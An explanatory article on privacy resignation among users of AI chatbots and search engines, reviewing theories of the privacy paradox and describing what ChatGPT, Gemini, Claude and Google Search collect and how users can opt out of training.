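# Privacy resignation among users of AI and search platforms: why people accept data collection they say they dislike

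## What privacy resignation is

Privacy resignation, which some researchers call digital resignation, is the state of people who want control over what companies know about them but believe they cannot have it. It interests researchers because many people say they dislike data collection but keep using the search engines, social networks and AI chatbots that collect their data. This gap between people's stated concern about privacy and what they do to protect it is called the privacy paradox, and resignation is one of several proposed explanations for it.

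Rival explanations are hard to tell apart even in an ordinary case. A woman dislikes the idea of an AI company training its models on her conversations, but she has never opened the chatbot setting that controls this. One evening her left hand goes numb, and she tells the chatbot about it, along with her age and the medicines she takes. Anyone with access to her account could see what she typed and whether the setting allowed training, but at least three states of mind would leave the same record.

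A user who accepts data collection she says she dislikes may be indifferent to it. It is easy to tell a pollster that you dislike something, and perhaps her dislike goes no deeper than that. In *Studying the Internet Experience*, Brown (2001) suspected this of some of the English internet users he interviewed for the computer company Hewlett-Packard. He thought they may have felt that a reasonable person ought to worry about privacy, though they would not have spent money or effort on it.

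People who dislike data collection may accept it as a trade, because an immediate answer is worth more to them than avoiding any harm that might follow. Privacy calculus is the theory that people disclose data when they expect the benefit to outweigh the risk. Advertisers and retailers who oppose regulation like to describe their customers this way, as "privacy pragmatists" who make informed choices. In an article for Policy & Internet, Nora Draper contrasted these pragmatists with the "privacy resigned".

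Or she may be resigned. She would rather the company did not have the description of her hand, but she supposes it will keep and use the text however she sets the switch, and that her phone maker and insurer already know as much.

These women differ in what would change their behavior, which a record of one evening's use would not show. Convincing proof that the switch works would probably lead the resigned woman to use it, but the indifferent one wouldn't care. News of a leak would make the trader more careful, because the risk she weighs against the benefits has gone up. The same news might leave the resigned woman unhappier but no more careful, because she believes nothing she does affects the risk.

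People also mix the three, and some have never heard of the setting. One shopper combined a trade with resignation when Brown asked about store loyalty cards, saying that they wanted the "freebies", that everybody has a couple of these cards, and that "there's not much you can do about it".

### The two-part definition

*The corporate cultivation of digital resignation* (Draper and Turow, 2019) defines people as resigned when they want to control the information that digital companies hold about them but feel unable to do so. Someone who wants control and thinks she has it is not resigned, even if she never uses it, and neither is someone who thinks control is impossible but never wanted it. To identify resigned people, a survey therefore needs one question about whether they want control and another about whether they feel able to exercise it. A poll that measures only whether people feel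 in control will also count some who do not care.

The definition leaves out conduct, so whether resigned people protect themselves less is a question for research rather than something true by definition. Some resigned people still take precautions. *What Can I Really Do?* (Hargittai and Marwick, 2016) reports on ten focus groups with forty students and recent graduates in the American Midwest. Many of them thought privacy violations were inevitable, yet they used pseudonyms, deleted cookies and kept several accounts. One 28-year-old woman used her browser's incognito mode because it was easy, without knowing how much it helped. Hargittai and Marwick call this attitude "resigned pragmatism".

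Older research had no category for resigned people. Alan Westin, who ran more than thirty surveys of Americans between 1978 and 2004, sorted respondents into "fundamentalists" (very concerned and ready to act on it), "pragmatists" (who weigh risks against benefits) and the "unconcerned". A resigned person can express the same concerns as a fundamentalist but do as little about them as someone in the unconcerned group.

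### Where the phrase "privacy paradox" came from

Researchers noticed the gap between people's stated privacy attitudes and their behavior before they settled on a name for it. In a 2000 experiment described in Solove's *The Myth of the Privacy Paradox* (2021), Sarah Spiekermann, Jens Grossklags and Bettina Berendt had people shop online with an animated sales bot, which asked many personal questions that had little to do with the purchase. Although participants had signed an agreement that an anonymous buyer could have their data, most told the bot enough in a single session to build a revealing profile of them. For many, this contradicted the privacy attitudes they had reported.

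Brown used the phrase in a report of March 2001. He had listened to people complain about companies tracking them online, then found that all but one carried a loyalty card, which he called "something of a 'privacy paradox'". The term is usually credited to later authors. Hargittai and Marwick trace it to Susan Barnes, whose 2006 article concerned teenagers who posted personal details on social networks and were then surprised when their parents read them. Solove traces it to a 2007 article by Patricia Norberg, Daniel Horne and David Horne, who compared the information people intended to disclose with what they actually disclosed.

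The phrase "privacy paradox" has described gaps between complaints and shopping habits, between adults' worry and teenagers' openness, and between intentions and actions. By the time Solove wrote, a Google Scholar search for it returned more than 8,000 results. He objects to the word "paradox" because a general attitude and a decision about one piece of data in one situation are different things and need not match. The phrase can still label the observed gap without implying that people contradict themselves.

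### Neighbouring terms

Privacy resignation is closely related to privacy cynicism and privacy fatigue, which different researchers defined separately. Hoffmann, Lutz and Ranzini (2016), in *Privacy cynicism*, drew on research on cynical employees and voters. They defined privacy cynicism as an attitude of uncertainty, powerlessness and mistrust towards the way online services handle data, which makes protection seem futile. Lutz, Hoffmann and Ranzini later added resignation to that list in *Data capitalism and the user*, and Lutz and Hoffmann (2023), in *Privacy cynicism*, treat it as one of cynicism's four dimensions. Choi, Park and Jung (2018), in *The role of privacy fatigue in online privacy behavior*, instead drew on research on burnout and gave privacy fatigue two dimensions, emotional exhaustion and cynicism.

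Hargittai and Marwick call what their students expressed apathy, a word that is easy to misread because these students did care. In *Privacy Fallacies and Fatalism*, fatalism is the belief that privacy is dead or dying, which has returned with each new technology from early photography to AI. The table compares the five terms and gives a thought that the woman with the numb hand might have for each.

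| Term | Meaning | What she might think |
|---|---|---|
| Privacy resignation | Wanting control over one's data while believing that one cannot have it | "I'd switch it off if I thought that did anything." |
| Privacy cynicism | Mistrust, uncertainty, powerlessness and resignation about how services handle data, which make protection seem futile | "They say the switch works. They would say that." |
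| Privacy fatigue | Exhaustion and cynicism from having to manage one's privacy again and again | "Not another settings page." |
| Privacy apathy | Giving up on protection, wholly or in part, because little seems possible | "I used to check these things." |
| Privacy fatalism | The belief that loss of privacy is inevitable whatever one does | "It all gets out in the end." |

Fatalism is the belief half of resignation. A fatalist may mind the loss or may not.

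Researchers do not keep these terms distinct. *Online Privacy Fatigue* (2023), a review of 23 empirical studies, found that fatigue is variously described as exhaustion, cynicism, helplessness or powerlessness, and that 17 of the studies tie it to a loss of control. A study's questionnaire is therefore a better guide to what it measured than its title, since studies of "fatigue" may use different questions from one another and much the same questions as studies with other terms in their titles.

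Collective-vulnerability reasoning and low self-efficacy also feed resignation. Collective-vulnerability reasoning is the inference that because everyone's data is exposed, one's own exposure matters less or cannot be helped. A participant in the German discussion groups that Hoffmann and colleagues ran in 2014 said, "I am just one among many and the risk is unavoidable." Self-efficacy is a person's belief that they can carry out a protective step, which differs from the belief that the step would help. A 20-year-old man in Hargittai and Marwick's groups lacked self-efficacy because he did not think of himself as tech-savvy and wondered what he could really do against hackers. One of the German participants worked with computers and knew how to protect data, but had concluded that encrypting everything was too much effort. Teaching people where the settings are might help the 20-year-old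 but would do little for the German participant.

### Privacy from whom, and by what means

The woman with the numb hand might worry that her husband will pick up her phone and read the conversation, or that the company will store it and train on it. *Aliases, creeping, and wall cleaning* (Raynes-Goldie, 2010), based on a year among young Facebook users in Toronto, distinguishes these two worries. The first is about social privacy, which is privacy from other people, and the second is about institutional privacy, which is privacy from companies and states. Other researchers, including Wang, Dienlin and Metzger, call the two "horizontal" and "vertical" privacy. They can overlap, since an employer who reads an employee's posts is both an institution and a person the employee knows.

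The young people Raynes-Goldie studied cared a great deal about privacy, mostly social privacy. Hargittai and Marwick's students also talked more about embarrassment and quarrels than about technology companies, and many could not name any harm an institution might do them other than financial harm. Social threats are easier to notice and respond to. A person can leave a photograph off Facebook and know that her aunt will not find it there, but she has no similar way to see what happens on a company's servers. Hoffmann and colleagues accordingly link resignation and cynicism mainly to institutional threats to privacy.

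Search engines and chatbots mostly raise questions about privacy from institutions, because people usually use them without an audience of friends. But much of the early work on the privacy paradox counted what students posted on Facebook and MySpace. How freely people post to friends reveals little about how they feel about a company logging their searches, so those findings should be applied to chatbots only with caution.

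Protective behaviour is any step that limits the collection or use of one's data. The main kinds are these:

- withholding, such as leaving out a name or not asking the question at all;
- giving false details, such as a pseudonym or a wrong date of birth;
- changing settings, including a browser's private mode;
- deleting conversations, search history or cookies;
- opting out, for instance of the sale of one's data or of its use in training;
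- switching to a service that collects less;
- quitting.

How much protection a study finds depends heavily on which of these it counts. Few people quit, and Hoffmann and colleagues note that alternative search engines had won only a small share of the market. But self-censorship was the only technique that Hargittai and Marwick's students widely agreed on. Withholding information also leaves almost no trace. The woman may have left out that her mother had multiple sclerosis, and a log of her conversation would not show that she had. Studies based on usage records will miss such precautions, and studies that ask people directly depend on people's memory.

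### Correlations and base rates

Many studies of resignation report correlations. A correlation coefficient, r, is a number between −1 and +1 that measures how closely two quantities move together across a group of people. Suppose a survey gives each person a resignation score and counts the protective steps they take. To find r, the researcher measures how far each figure is above or below the group's average, in units of the typical spread (the standard deviation), multiplies each person's two results together, and averages the products over everyone. If people with high resignation tend to take few steps, r is negative. If the two have no linear relation, r is about zero. Squaring r gives the share of the variation in one quantity that goes along with variation in the other, so an r of −0.2 corresponds to 4%, which would be a real tendency with many exceptions.

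A correlation between resignation and inaction does not show that one causes the other. Resigned people may do less to protect their privacy because they think it is useless. Or people who have never tried may call protection hopeless to excuse themselves, which is close to the purpose Hoffmann and colleagues think cynicism serves. Low skill could also cause both the hopelessness and the inaction.

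The other tool is the base rate, meaning how common something is in the whole population. The share of resigned people among those who accept data collection is informative only when compared with the share among everybody, or among those who refuse. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 800 of 1,000 chatbot users leave training switched on, and 480 of those 800 (60%) are resigned. A headline reporting that figure could make resignation sound like the explanation for their acceptance. But if 120 of the 200 who switched training off are also resigned, the rate is 60% in both groups and among all 1,000 users, so knowing whether someone is resigned doesn't help predict whether they accept. If instead 560 of the 800 (70%) and only 40 of the 200 (20%) were resigned, resignation and acceptance would be clearly correlated, with an r of about 0.4.

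The same gap limits what one of the best-known figures in the field can show. Solove cites a 2005 study by Alessandro Acquisti and Jens Grossklags in which 87.5% of people who were highly concerned about the collection of details such as their name and address had signed up for a loyalty card using their real ones. Without the rate among unconcerned people, that figure isn't enough to show hypocrisy or helplessness. If 88% of unconcerned people had done the same, concern made almost no difference. If 99% had, concerned people held back about twelve times as often.

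## Theories of why worried people do not protect themselves

Worried people protect their data only if they know enough to judge the harm, think it outweighs what they would give up, have the energy to act, and believe that acting would work. Theories of the privacy paradox mostly differ over which of these conditions fails. They offer different explanations for why the woman who told a chatbot about her numb hand never changed the training setting.

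### Trading data for a benefit

According to the privacy calculus, people who disclose data despite their worries have weighed the benefit against the risk and decided that disclosing is worth it. Their behavior doesn't contradict their worries, since they can dislike data collection and still accept it, just as people can dislike paying rent and still pay it. *The Privacy Paradox Is a Misnomer* (Cofone, 2026) rejects this account but lists its early sources, including the economist George Stigler, who argued in 1980 that voluntary dealings under ordinary competition lead people to provide the efficient amount of information.

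The only harm that should count in this sum is the harm that disclosure adds. Let B be the value of the answer to her, H the cost of the harm if it happens, p₁ the chance of harm if she discloses, and p₀ the chance if she does not. She should disclose when

B > (p₁ − p₀) × H

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a user values the answer to a question at $5 and that a privacy harm, such as a higher insurance premium, would cost her $2,000. If she thinks typing the question raises the chance of that harm from 1 in 1,000 to 3 in 1,000, the expected cost of typing it is $4, so she types it. If news of a leak persuades her that typing it would raise the chance to 11 in 1,000, the expected cost is $20, so she doesn't. But if she thinks the chance is 11 in 1,000 whether or not she types it, typing adds no expected cost, and she would do it even for an answer worth one cent.

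A woman who believes that is resigned, and her arithmetic is as sound as the trader's.

Marketers and some academics go beyond the privacy calculus and claim that people know what they are giving up and are content with the exchange. The law professor James Cooper, writing for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce Foundation in 2017, described consumers as "largely comfortable with the tradeoffs they make in their digital lives" and wanted the Federal Trade Commission to bring fewer privacy cases. Another law professor, Omri Ben-Shahar, calls the exchange of data for free services a "Grand Bargain" and says the "ticklish few" who object can change their settings or buy anonymizing services for less than $100 a year. Marketers' evidence that people are content can be weak. In 2014 Yahoo Advertising reported that roughly two-thirds of consumers found it acceptable, or were neutral, when marketers used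 their online behavior to improve ads, but that figure combines people who approve with people who have no opinion.

Accepting a deal also does not show that a person thinks it is fair. In *The Tradeoff Fallacy* (2015), Turow, Hennessy and Draper asked Americans whether they would let a supermarket record their purchases in return for discounts. Two in five of those who said yes rejected a similar exchange when asked about it as a general principle.

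### Immediate benefits and uncertain harms

Alessandro Acquisti and Jens Grossklags, whose work Solove reviews, argue that people have a limited capacity to work through complicated choices and tend to favor immediate gratification. On this account, a woman who had resolved to be careful with health information typed in her symptom when her hand went numb, and later regretted it. An answer was seconds away and any harm was perhaps years off, so she gave the harm much less weight than she had when she made the resolution.

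Economists call the pattern behind this hyperbolic discounting: people discount a reward steeply for a delay that starts now and less steeply for one that starts later. A person may prefer $100 today to $125 in a year, yet prefer $125 in two years to $100 in one year, although the extra wait is a year in both cases.

Cofone points out that someone with perfect self-control could also choose $100 today over $125 in a year, yet choose $125 in two years over $100 in one, if they did not know how risky it was to wait. Suppose the payer is equally likely to be sound, in which case it always pays, or shaky, in which case it has a 50% chance of going bust each year. It has a 75% chance of lasting one year, so $125 in a year is worth about $94, and $100 today is better. A payer that survives the first year is more likely to be sound, so its chance of lasting a second year is 83%. Seen from today,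 $100 in a year is worth $75 and $125 in two years is worth about $78, so the later payment is better.

Cofone applies this to privacy by analogy, replacing the uncertain payment with an uncertain harm. People cannot know the chance that a company will leak or misuse what they tell it. An evening spent on privacy settings is a definite loss, while the harm it might prevent is hard to picture. If nothing bad has happened so far, people may assume that nothing will.

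Temptation and uncertainty lead to different predictions about what people would pay for. Someone who knows that she gives in to temptation will pay to commit to a choice in advance. Someone who is unsure of the risk will pay to postpone the decision until she learns more. Cofone offered 357 people Starbucks vouchers that were worth $2 more if they let a website publish their name and favorite drink. In one group, 17 of 118 gave up a dollar to postpone the choice. In another, 12 of 120 gave up a dollar to lock in the private voucher early. That difference is too small to settle much. When deciding early cost a dollar, 73 of 120 people postponed, which fits Cofone's theory, but they may also have just wanted to keep the dollar.

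Regret also helps to distinguish temptation from uncertainty. People who gave in to temptation should feel as dieters do after breaking a diet, while people who were uncertain should feel surprised. Cofone thinks privacy complaints mostly express surprise at an unforeseen use of data, though he says this is a casual impression.

If uncertainty is the obstacle, clearer information should help, so Cofone wants readable privacy policies and a right to have data erased later. Solove doubts that information can do very much. He cites Aleecia McDonald and Lorrie Cranor's estimate that a person would need 201 hours a year to read every relevant privacy notice. Even then, she would know what each company collects but not what someone could infer by combining the records, a problem Solove calls the "aggregation effect". The chatbot's maker could explain exactly how it stores her question, and she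 still could not tell what the question would reveal when combined with her pharmacy receipts.

### Fatigue as a form of burnout

Choi and colleagues modeled privacy fatigue on burnout at work, in which constant demands tire workers, who then distance themselves from the job and do the minimum. Cookie banners, new terms of service and settings that move after an update place similar demands on users. Each takes only a moment, but they keep coming, and eventually a tired user clicks whatever makes the box go away.

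Solove gives himself as an example. He used to spend a lot of time opting out of mailed catalogs, but they kept multiplying and he gave up. He thinks nearly everyone eventually reaches such a limit.

An exhausted user, unlike a resigned one, may still believe that privacy settings work. A single switch covering every service should therefore help her at once, while an extra menu of detailed options would probably make her worse off. A resigned user who thinks companies ignore the settings would use neither.

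### Cynicism as a way of coping

Hoffmann and colleagues begin with someone who wants a service but mistrusts the company that runs it. She worries about her data but lacks the skill to protect it. Using the service anyway would cause cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of acting against one's own beliefs. She can relieve it by concluding that protection is futile and that forces outside her control will be to blame for any harm. She can then keep using the service, still worried, without needing to excuse her failure to act.

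In the cynicism theory, people come to believe that protecting their privacy is futile partly because the belief is convenient. Cynicism lets people take risks much as trust does, even though cynical people expect the company to behave badly. Hoffmann and colleagues considered trust as an explanation of the privacy paradox and found little sign that people trust the large services they use.

They illustrated the theory with discussions held in Germany in autumn 2014. Twelve groups of eight people met in Berlin and Frankfurt, and another 96 people completed ten days of online discussion. The researchers recruited participants from seven types of internet user, from young enthusiasts to elderly people who hardly went online. They grouped the comments on privacy under uncertainty, powerlessness, mistrust and resignation. "Who seriously believes you have control over your data online?" one participant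 asked. Another said that hiding one's digital footprint would mean becoming a dropout living in the mountains. A third had heard that PayPal had been hacked and felt that so much of their data was already "buzzing around online" that nothing could reverse it.

These discussions show that ordinary users talk this way. They are weaker evidence for the theory, because the researchers searched the transcripts for statements that matched elements of cynicism already taken from earlier literature. Nobody measured whether cynical people felt less tension than others, so the idea that cynicism relieves tension remains a conjecture.

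Hoffmann and colleagues predict that cynicism weakens the effect of concern on how much people protect themselves. For example, among people who are not cynical, the unworried might take two protective steps and the worried five, while cynics might take two when unworried and only three when worried. Testing this requires comparing worried and unworried people at each level of cynicism, since an average over everyone would hide the difference. Hoffmann and colleagues also expect users to be more cynical about companies with both a bad reputation and a dominant market share, because users mistrust these companies and find them hard to leave.

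The researchers are less certain how skill affects cynicism. They first expected skilled users to be less cynical because they would feel less powerless. But some skilled participants were cynical because they understood the dangers better. One of them, the participant who thought encrypting everything was too much effort, described acquaintances who insisted that security software was important and then handed over their passwords and credit card details.

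### Resignation as a rational response

Draper and Turow regard digital resignation as a rational response to consumer surveillance and argue that routine corporate practices encourage it. In their account, people want control over their data, find that companies have made it hard to exercise, conclude that trying is pointless and give up. The companies benefit when they do.

Under American law, a company may in most cases treat people as having consented if its privacy policy reveals what it does with their data, and opting out is quite complex (Turow, Lelkes and colleagues, 2023). Laws that give people more control still leave the work to them. The California Consumer Privacy Act, for example, lets people ask a company what data it holds about them and forbid it to sell that data. Solove compares this effort to emptying the ocean with a few cups. He objects that people can write only to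 companies they have heard of, that thousands of organizations hold data, and that a list of what a company has collected does not reveal how it will use it.

Companies can also give users controls that do little to limit the company's own use of their data. In *We aren't “rational actors” when it comes to privacy*, published in Policy & Internet, Draper notes that someone who posts a photograph can choose who sees it but has little say over how the company uses the data about who liked or shared it. When something goes wrong, people tend to blame the person who posted it for getting the settings wrong. She mentions the anthropologists Peter Benson and Stuart Kirsch, who described cultivating resignation as a corporate strategy to discourage collective action. She leaves open whether companies are doing this deliberately, though the effect on users could be the same either way.

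A particular step can be useful even if nobody can manage all of her data. Solove admits that partial effort reduces some risk and that some protective steps are easy and inexpensive. If a chatbot has one switch that stops training on a user's conversations, the 201 hours needed to read privacy notices are no reason to leave it alone. A rational user would skip it only if she thought the company would ignore it, or if she cared too little about training to bother with a few clicks. Draper and Turow's theory is therefore most persuasive where users would have to deal with thousands of companies or cannot check whether their choices are followed, and least persuasive for a single setting that works.

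The 2015 survey by Turow and colleagues gives this account mixed support. They found that people who knew more about marketing practices were more likely to be resigned, which suggests that resignation is partly a matter of being well informed. But they found no statistical relationship between being resigned and accepting a supermarket discount. They stressed that 57% of those who accepted the discount were resigned. More than half of all respondents were also resigned, so this figure is weak evidence that resignation led people to accept.

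### Learned helplessness

Learned helplessness is Martin Seligman and Steven Maier's account of how animals come to stop trying. In 1967 they gave dogs in harnesses a series of electric shocks. Some dogs could stop the shock by pressing a panel. Each of the others was paired with one of these dogs and received shocks of the same length, but could not stop them. They later put the dogs in a box where they could escape shocks by jumping over a low barrier. Most of the dogs that had been unable to stop the earlier shocks made little attempt to escape, while those that had controlled their shocks or had never been shocked usually learned to jump. In 2016 Seligman and Maier revised their explanation, concluding that passivity is the default reaction to prolonged bad events and that animals learn they have control, rather than learning helplessness.

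Learned helplessness may help explain why people who worry about privacy do not protect it. In The Conversation's *Why people don't demand data privacy* (2025), the media scholars Rohan Grover and Josh Widera write of people "conditioned to feel helpless", whom nudges towards different choices are unlikely to help much. Helplessness learned in one place can spread to another. After years of cookie banners that seem to change nothing, a person might ignore a chatbot setting that does work.

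The cases differ in other ways. The dogs felt their own efforts fail, but people who opt out seldom find out whether it worked. Their sense of futility often comes from the news, as it did for the German participant who heard about PayPal. The dogs were also mistaken in believing they could not escape the second box, but a resigned user may be right that she cannot escape data collection. She may still use pseudonyms or delete her cookies, as Hargittai and Marwick's students did, whereas the dogs were generally passive.

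If the analogy holds, telling people they have control should reduce their resignation less than letting them experience it. Seligman and his colleagues later taught some of the dogs to escape by repeatedly dragging them over the barrier on a leash until they jumped by themselves. For a chatbot user, the nearest equivalent might be deleting a conversation and then being able to confirm that it was gone.

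### Data disaffection

*Data disaffection* (Grover, Widera and Ananny, 2025) is about feelings more than beliefs. It defines data disaffection as "the structural cultivation of accepting data accumulation as inevitable". In individuals this appears as resignation and cynicism, and the paper argues that it also shapes how companies work.

In their article for The Conversation, Grover and Widera describe the individual side as "an intentional numbness". People keep hearing that someone will collect and misuse their data. This makes them anxious, and they turn away from the subject to keep going, much as some people avoid the news. Their example is from June 2025, when the Trump administration gave Immigration and Customs Enforcement access to a huge database of Medicaid recipients. Privacy advocates raised the alarm, but Grover and Widera suppose that most people shrugged.

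Some warnings about privacy could therefore backfire, because a numb user would stop reading them, whereas a purely calculating user would welcome any accurate warning. Grover and Widera think that talk of "the end of privacy" helps to bring it about, and that news stories about surveillance add to the sense of helplessness when they mention no remedy. They would prefer stories that treat data collection as a political choice people can contest.

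Numbness is hard to recognize. A person who has deliberately stopped feeling anything about data collection and a person who never cared could give a pollster identical answers. Researchers would need independent evidence, such as signs that the person used to worry or avoids the topic when it comes up. Without it, they could count both concern and indifference as confirmation of the theory.

### Solove's case that there is no paradox

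Solove thinks the gap between attitude and behavior requires none of these explanations, because a general attitude need not match a single decision. The decisions in the studies are about the risk of giving particular data to a particular recipient, and he argues that nobody can infer how much a person values privacy from one such decision.

Solove's best example is a German experiment in which two online stores sold the same DVDs. One store charged a euro less but asked for the buyer's monthly income and date of birth. Nearly everyone bought from it, though 75% had said they had a very strong interest in data protection. The researchers concluded that people were unwilling to pay for privacy. Solove replies that they were unwilling to pay a euro to hide their income from a store, in a country whose laws limited what the store could do with it. A woman who gives a retailer her address for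 a dollar would not sell it to a stalker at that price. She may also choose to disclose it and still value the right to choose, for herself and for others.

This refutes the idea that a discount reveals the price of privacy. It is less clear that it resolves the whole puzzle, because general concern should still affect some behavior. The psychologists Martin Fishbein and Icek Ajzen showed in 1974 that general attitudes to religion predicted any single religious act poorly but predicted a long list of such acts, taken together, quite well. The same should hold for privacy. If concern correlates at only 0.15 with each of 25 protective steps, and the steps correlate with one another at 0.1, then concern would correlate at about 0.4 with the total number of steps taken. A very worried person might have good reasons to skip any one step, but it would be odd if she took no more steps overall than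 someone who did not worry.

Solove could answer in two ways. People concerned about privacy as a public good might support stricter laws rather than change their own settings. Or worried people might skip most protective steps because they think even all of them together would hardly help, and he does call resignation a rational response. But by giving the second answer, he would concede that worried people's inaction needs explaining, which would put him on the side of Draper and Turow.

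### What each theory predicts

Most of these theories predict that a worried user will probably go on using the chatbot, but they differ on what would change her mind and how she would feel afterwards. Some entries in the table are the theorists' own predictions, and others follow from their arguments.

| Theory | Does resignation lower protection? | Does knowledge raise or lower resignation? | Does easier control change behavior? | Do people regret disclosure? |
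|---|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy calculus | Yes, if people think holding back would not reduce the risk | Either, depending on what they learn | Yes, because protection costs less | Rarely, unless they misjudged the risk |
| "Data for value" | Hardly, since most people are content | Little resignation to change | Little, since few want it | No |
| Temptation | Resignation is not the cause | No clear prediction | Mainly if people can commit in advance | Yes, like lapsed dieters |
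| Uncertainty (Cofone) | Resignation is not the cause | Lowers it, if the risk becomes clearer | Yes, especially if they can undo choices later | When an unforeseen use comes to light |
| Fatigue | Yes, through exhaustion | More to read may raise it | Yes, if there are fewer decisions to make | No clear prediction |
| Cynicism | Yes, by weakening the effect of concern | Skill may lower it, awareness of risk may raise it | Little while mistrust remains | Less, because they blame outside forces |
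| Digital resignation | Yes, where protection looks useless | Raises it while company practices stay the same | Yes, if the control is real and people believe in it | Resentment is likelier than regret |
| Learned helplessness | Yes, even where protection would work | Facts do little, and successful experience lowers it | Only once people have seen it work | No clear prediction |
| Data disaffection | Yes, because people avoid the subject | Raises it if no remedy comes with the facts | Little, unless people stop seeing collection as inevitable | Numbness would mute it |
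| Solove | Yes, and reasonably so | Knowledge is no cure | Only modestly | Depends on the data and its use |

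## What search and chatbot companies collect, and what their settings control

Whether resignation is a reasonable response, as Draper and Turow argue, depends partly on what companies' privacy settings do. Two academic audits have compared what chatbot companies publish about their settings. The audits and the companies' help pages suggest that a user can usually stop a company from training on her future chats, though this sometimes means losing her chat history. She generally cannot stop the company from storing what she types for a while, or from letting staff read some of it.

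### Two audits of chatbot policies

King, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *User Privacy and Large Language Models*, compared six American companies: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The Stanford team started with each company's main privacy policy as of May 2025, followed the links, and opened a new account with each chatbot to collect what a new user would see. They hand-coded the resulting 28 documents using categories drawn mainly from California's consumer privacy law.

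They found that all six companies appear to train future versions of their models on users' chats unless the user objects. The evidence is weakest for Amazon, whose written policies did not mention AI training. The team relied instead on a notice in Amazon's Nova chatbot that Amazon might keep users' chats and use them to improve its AI models. Anthropic was the last to change. Until it announced the switch in August 2025, its policy was to train only on chats from users who had opted in. The companies typically leave business customers' data out of training unless those customers opt in.

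Even researchers had trouble finding this out. OpenAI spread its rules over at least six documents, and nearly every company described some practices only in documents other than its main privacy policy.

*You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You?* (Christakis, 2026) covers ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, xAI's Grok and the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek. Christakis, a law professor in Grenoble, collected their policies, help pages, settings screens and warnings between 1 and 23 February 2026. He looked only at what ordinary users can see and did not test how the companies handle data internally.

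| Chatbot | Trains on chats by default? | What a user loses by refusing | What the company can still use | How long it keeps chats that staff review or software flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Yes | Nothing stated | Any conversation in which she rates a reply | No separate period given |
| Gemini | Yes, while "Keep Activity" is on | Saved chats, and in some regions features that rely on them | Chats connected with feedback she sends | Up to 3 years, even if she deletes her activity |
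| Claude | Yes, since September 2025 | Nothing stated | Flagged chats, to improve safety systems | Up to 2 years, and up to 7 for the safety scores |
| Grok | Yes | Nothing stated | Any conversation in which she rates a reply | No separate period given |
| DeepSeek | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | No separate period given |

Christakis writes in his summary that every major provider trains on user data by default, but his entry for DeepSeek is less definite because the company had not clearly explained its default.

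All five companies reserve the right to have people read users' chats, for example to investigate abuse. Christakis found that only Google warned users about this in plain terms, telling them not to type anything they wouldn't want a reviewer to see. The companies tend to describe reviewed chats as a limited subset, but users typically cannot find out whether theirs are included. Google and Anthropic detach a chat from the user's account before review, but this gives limited protection to someone who has typed her age, symptoms and the name of her clinic.

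Christakis thinks chats need stronger protection than searches because they reveal much more. Someone who searches for "symptoms headache nausea" discloses a worry, but if they tell a chatbot that the headaches have lasted three weeks, that they haven't told their wife because her mother is ill, and that they can't afford a specialist until next month, they also disclose their family situation and finances.

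Training adds a further risk because models can memorize some of the text they learn from. Christakis describes a 2026 experiment in which researchers at Stanford and Yale got Gemini 2.5 to reproduce 76.8% of the first Harry Potter novel. Private chats are probably much harder to extract, because an attacker usually would not know any of the text to start from. Christakis also notes that publicly documented cases of harm appear limited. The risk to users looks small, but they cannot estimate it, and Cofone thinks people put off dealing with risks of this kind.

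### Opting out on ChatGPT

According to the version of OpenAI's *Data controls in ChatGPT* online in November 2026, data sharing is on by default for personal Free, Plus and Pro accounts. Turning it off takes about a minute. A signed-in user on the web opens the account menu, selects Settings and then Data controls, and turns off "Improve the model for everyone". This does not delete or hide saved chats. The choice applies to the account on all devices, but someone who uses ChatGPT without signing in has to make it again in each browser.

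According to Beebom's *OpenAI Finally Relents; You Can Disable Model Training in ChatGPT*, users who wanted to opt out of model training without losing their chat history once had to file a request on a privacy portal, an option that OpenAI did not promote. Someone who looked into opting out then and gave up may still believe that it means losing their history.

The switch does not cover everything. If the user later clicks thumbs up or thumbs down on a reply, OpenAI may train on the entire conversation. Voice mode has a separate control, as does the extra material that OpenAI's coding tool, Codex, gathers from a programmer's files. Where ChatGPT shows ads, another setting can determine how OpenAI personalizes them.

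The switch also doesn't guarantee that nobody will read a chat. On a help page from December 2026, OpenAI lists four reasons why authorized staff and contractors may look at what users type: investigating abuse or security incidents, giving support, handling legal matters, and improving its models. Opting out removes only the last reason. OpenAI removes deleted chats from its systems within 30 days, unless it has already separated them from the account or must keep them for security or legal reasons.

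Suppose a woman tells a chatbot about her numb hand, then opts out of model training the next morning. OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* says only that the company will not train on new conversations after a user opts out, so she should also delete the old one. Anthropic's *How do I change my model improvement privacy settings?* says the company will also stop using stored chats for training, although they will stay in models it has already trained.

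### Opting out on Gemini

On Gemini, a user opens "Settings & help", then "Activity", and turns off "Keep activity". The steps are no harder than on ChatGPT, but the same switch controls both whether Google trains on her chats and whether it saves them for her. According to the October 2026 version of Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*, once she turns it off, her future chats no longer appear in her activity. She also loses Gemini's connection to Gmail and the rest of Google Workspace, and can no longer assign it tasks that need its remote browser.

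Google still keeps each new chat for 72 hours and may use human reviewers to help protect its users and the public. If a user sends feedback, Google also collects the last 24 hours of their chats, including any uploaded files, and may keep them for up to three years. Deleting activity does not delete chats that reviewers have seen, because Google has separated those chats from the user's account.

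Christakis objects that this design makes people accept training to get an ordinary convenience. A person with a continuing health problem will want to go back to last week's conversation. She could leave "Keep activity" on and ask about her hand in a temporary chat, which Google doesn't train on, but she would have no saved conversation to return to when the test results arrive. Under the privacy calculus, even someone who believes the switch works could sensibly leave it on, because refusing means giving up much more than it does on ChatGPT.

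### Opting out on Google Search

Google reorganized its Search settings in 2026 and was still rolling out the change in July, according to Google's *Find & manage Search Services History*. The new setting covers Search, Maps, Shopping, Flights, Hotels, Translate and News. When it is on, Google saves a signed-in user's searches, the results she views, the AI answers she gets, the places she looks at on Maps and the ads she clicks. If she shares a device, her history may include someone else's activity. Google uses this data to provide and improve its services, including by training AI models. It keeps the data it trains on for up to four years after disconnecting it from her account.

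To refuse, she opens My Google Activity, selects Search Services History and chooses "Turn off". Google then offers two options, "Turn off" and "Turn off and delete activity". If she picks the first, Google can keep using her old history until she deletes it or it is automatically deleted. She can still search as before, but she can't return to new searches later or resume new conversations in AI Mode, the chatbot-like version of Google Search.

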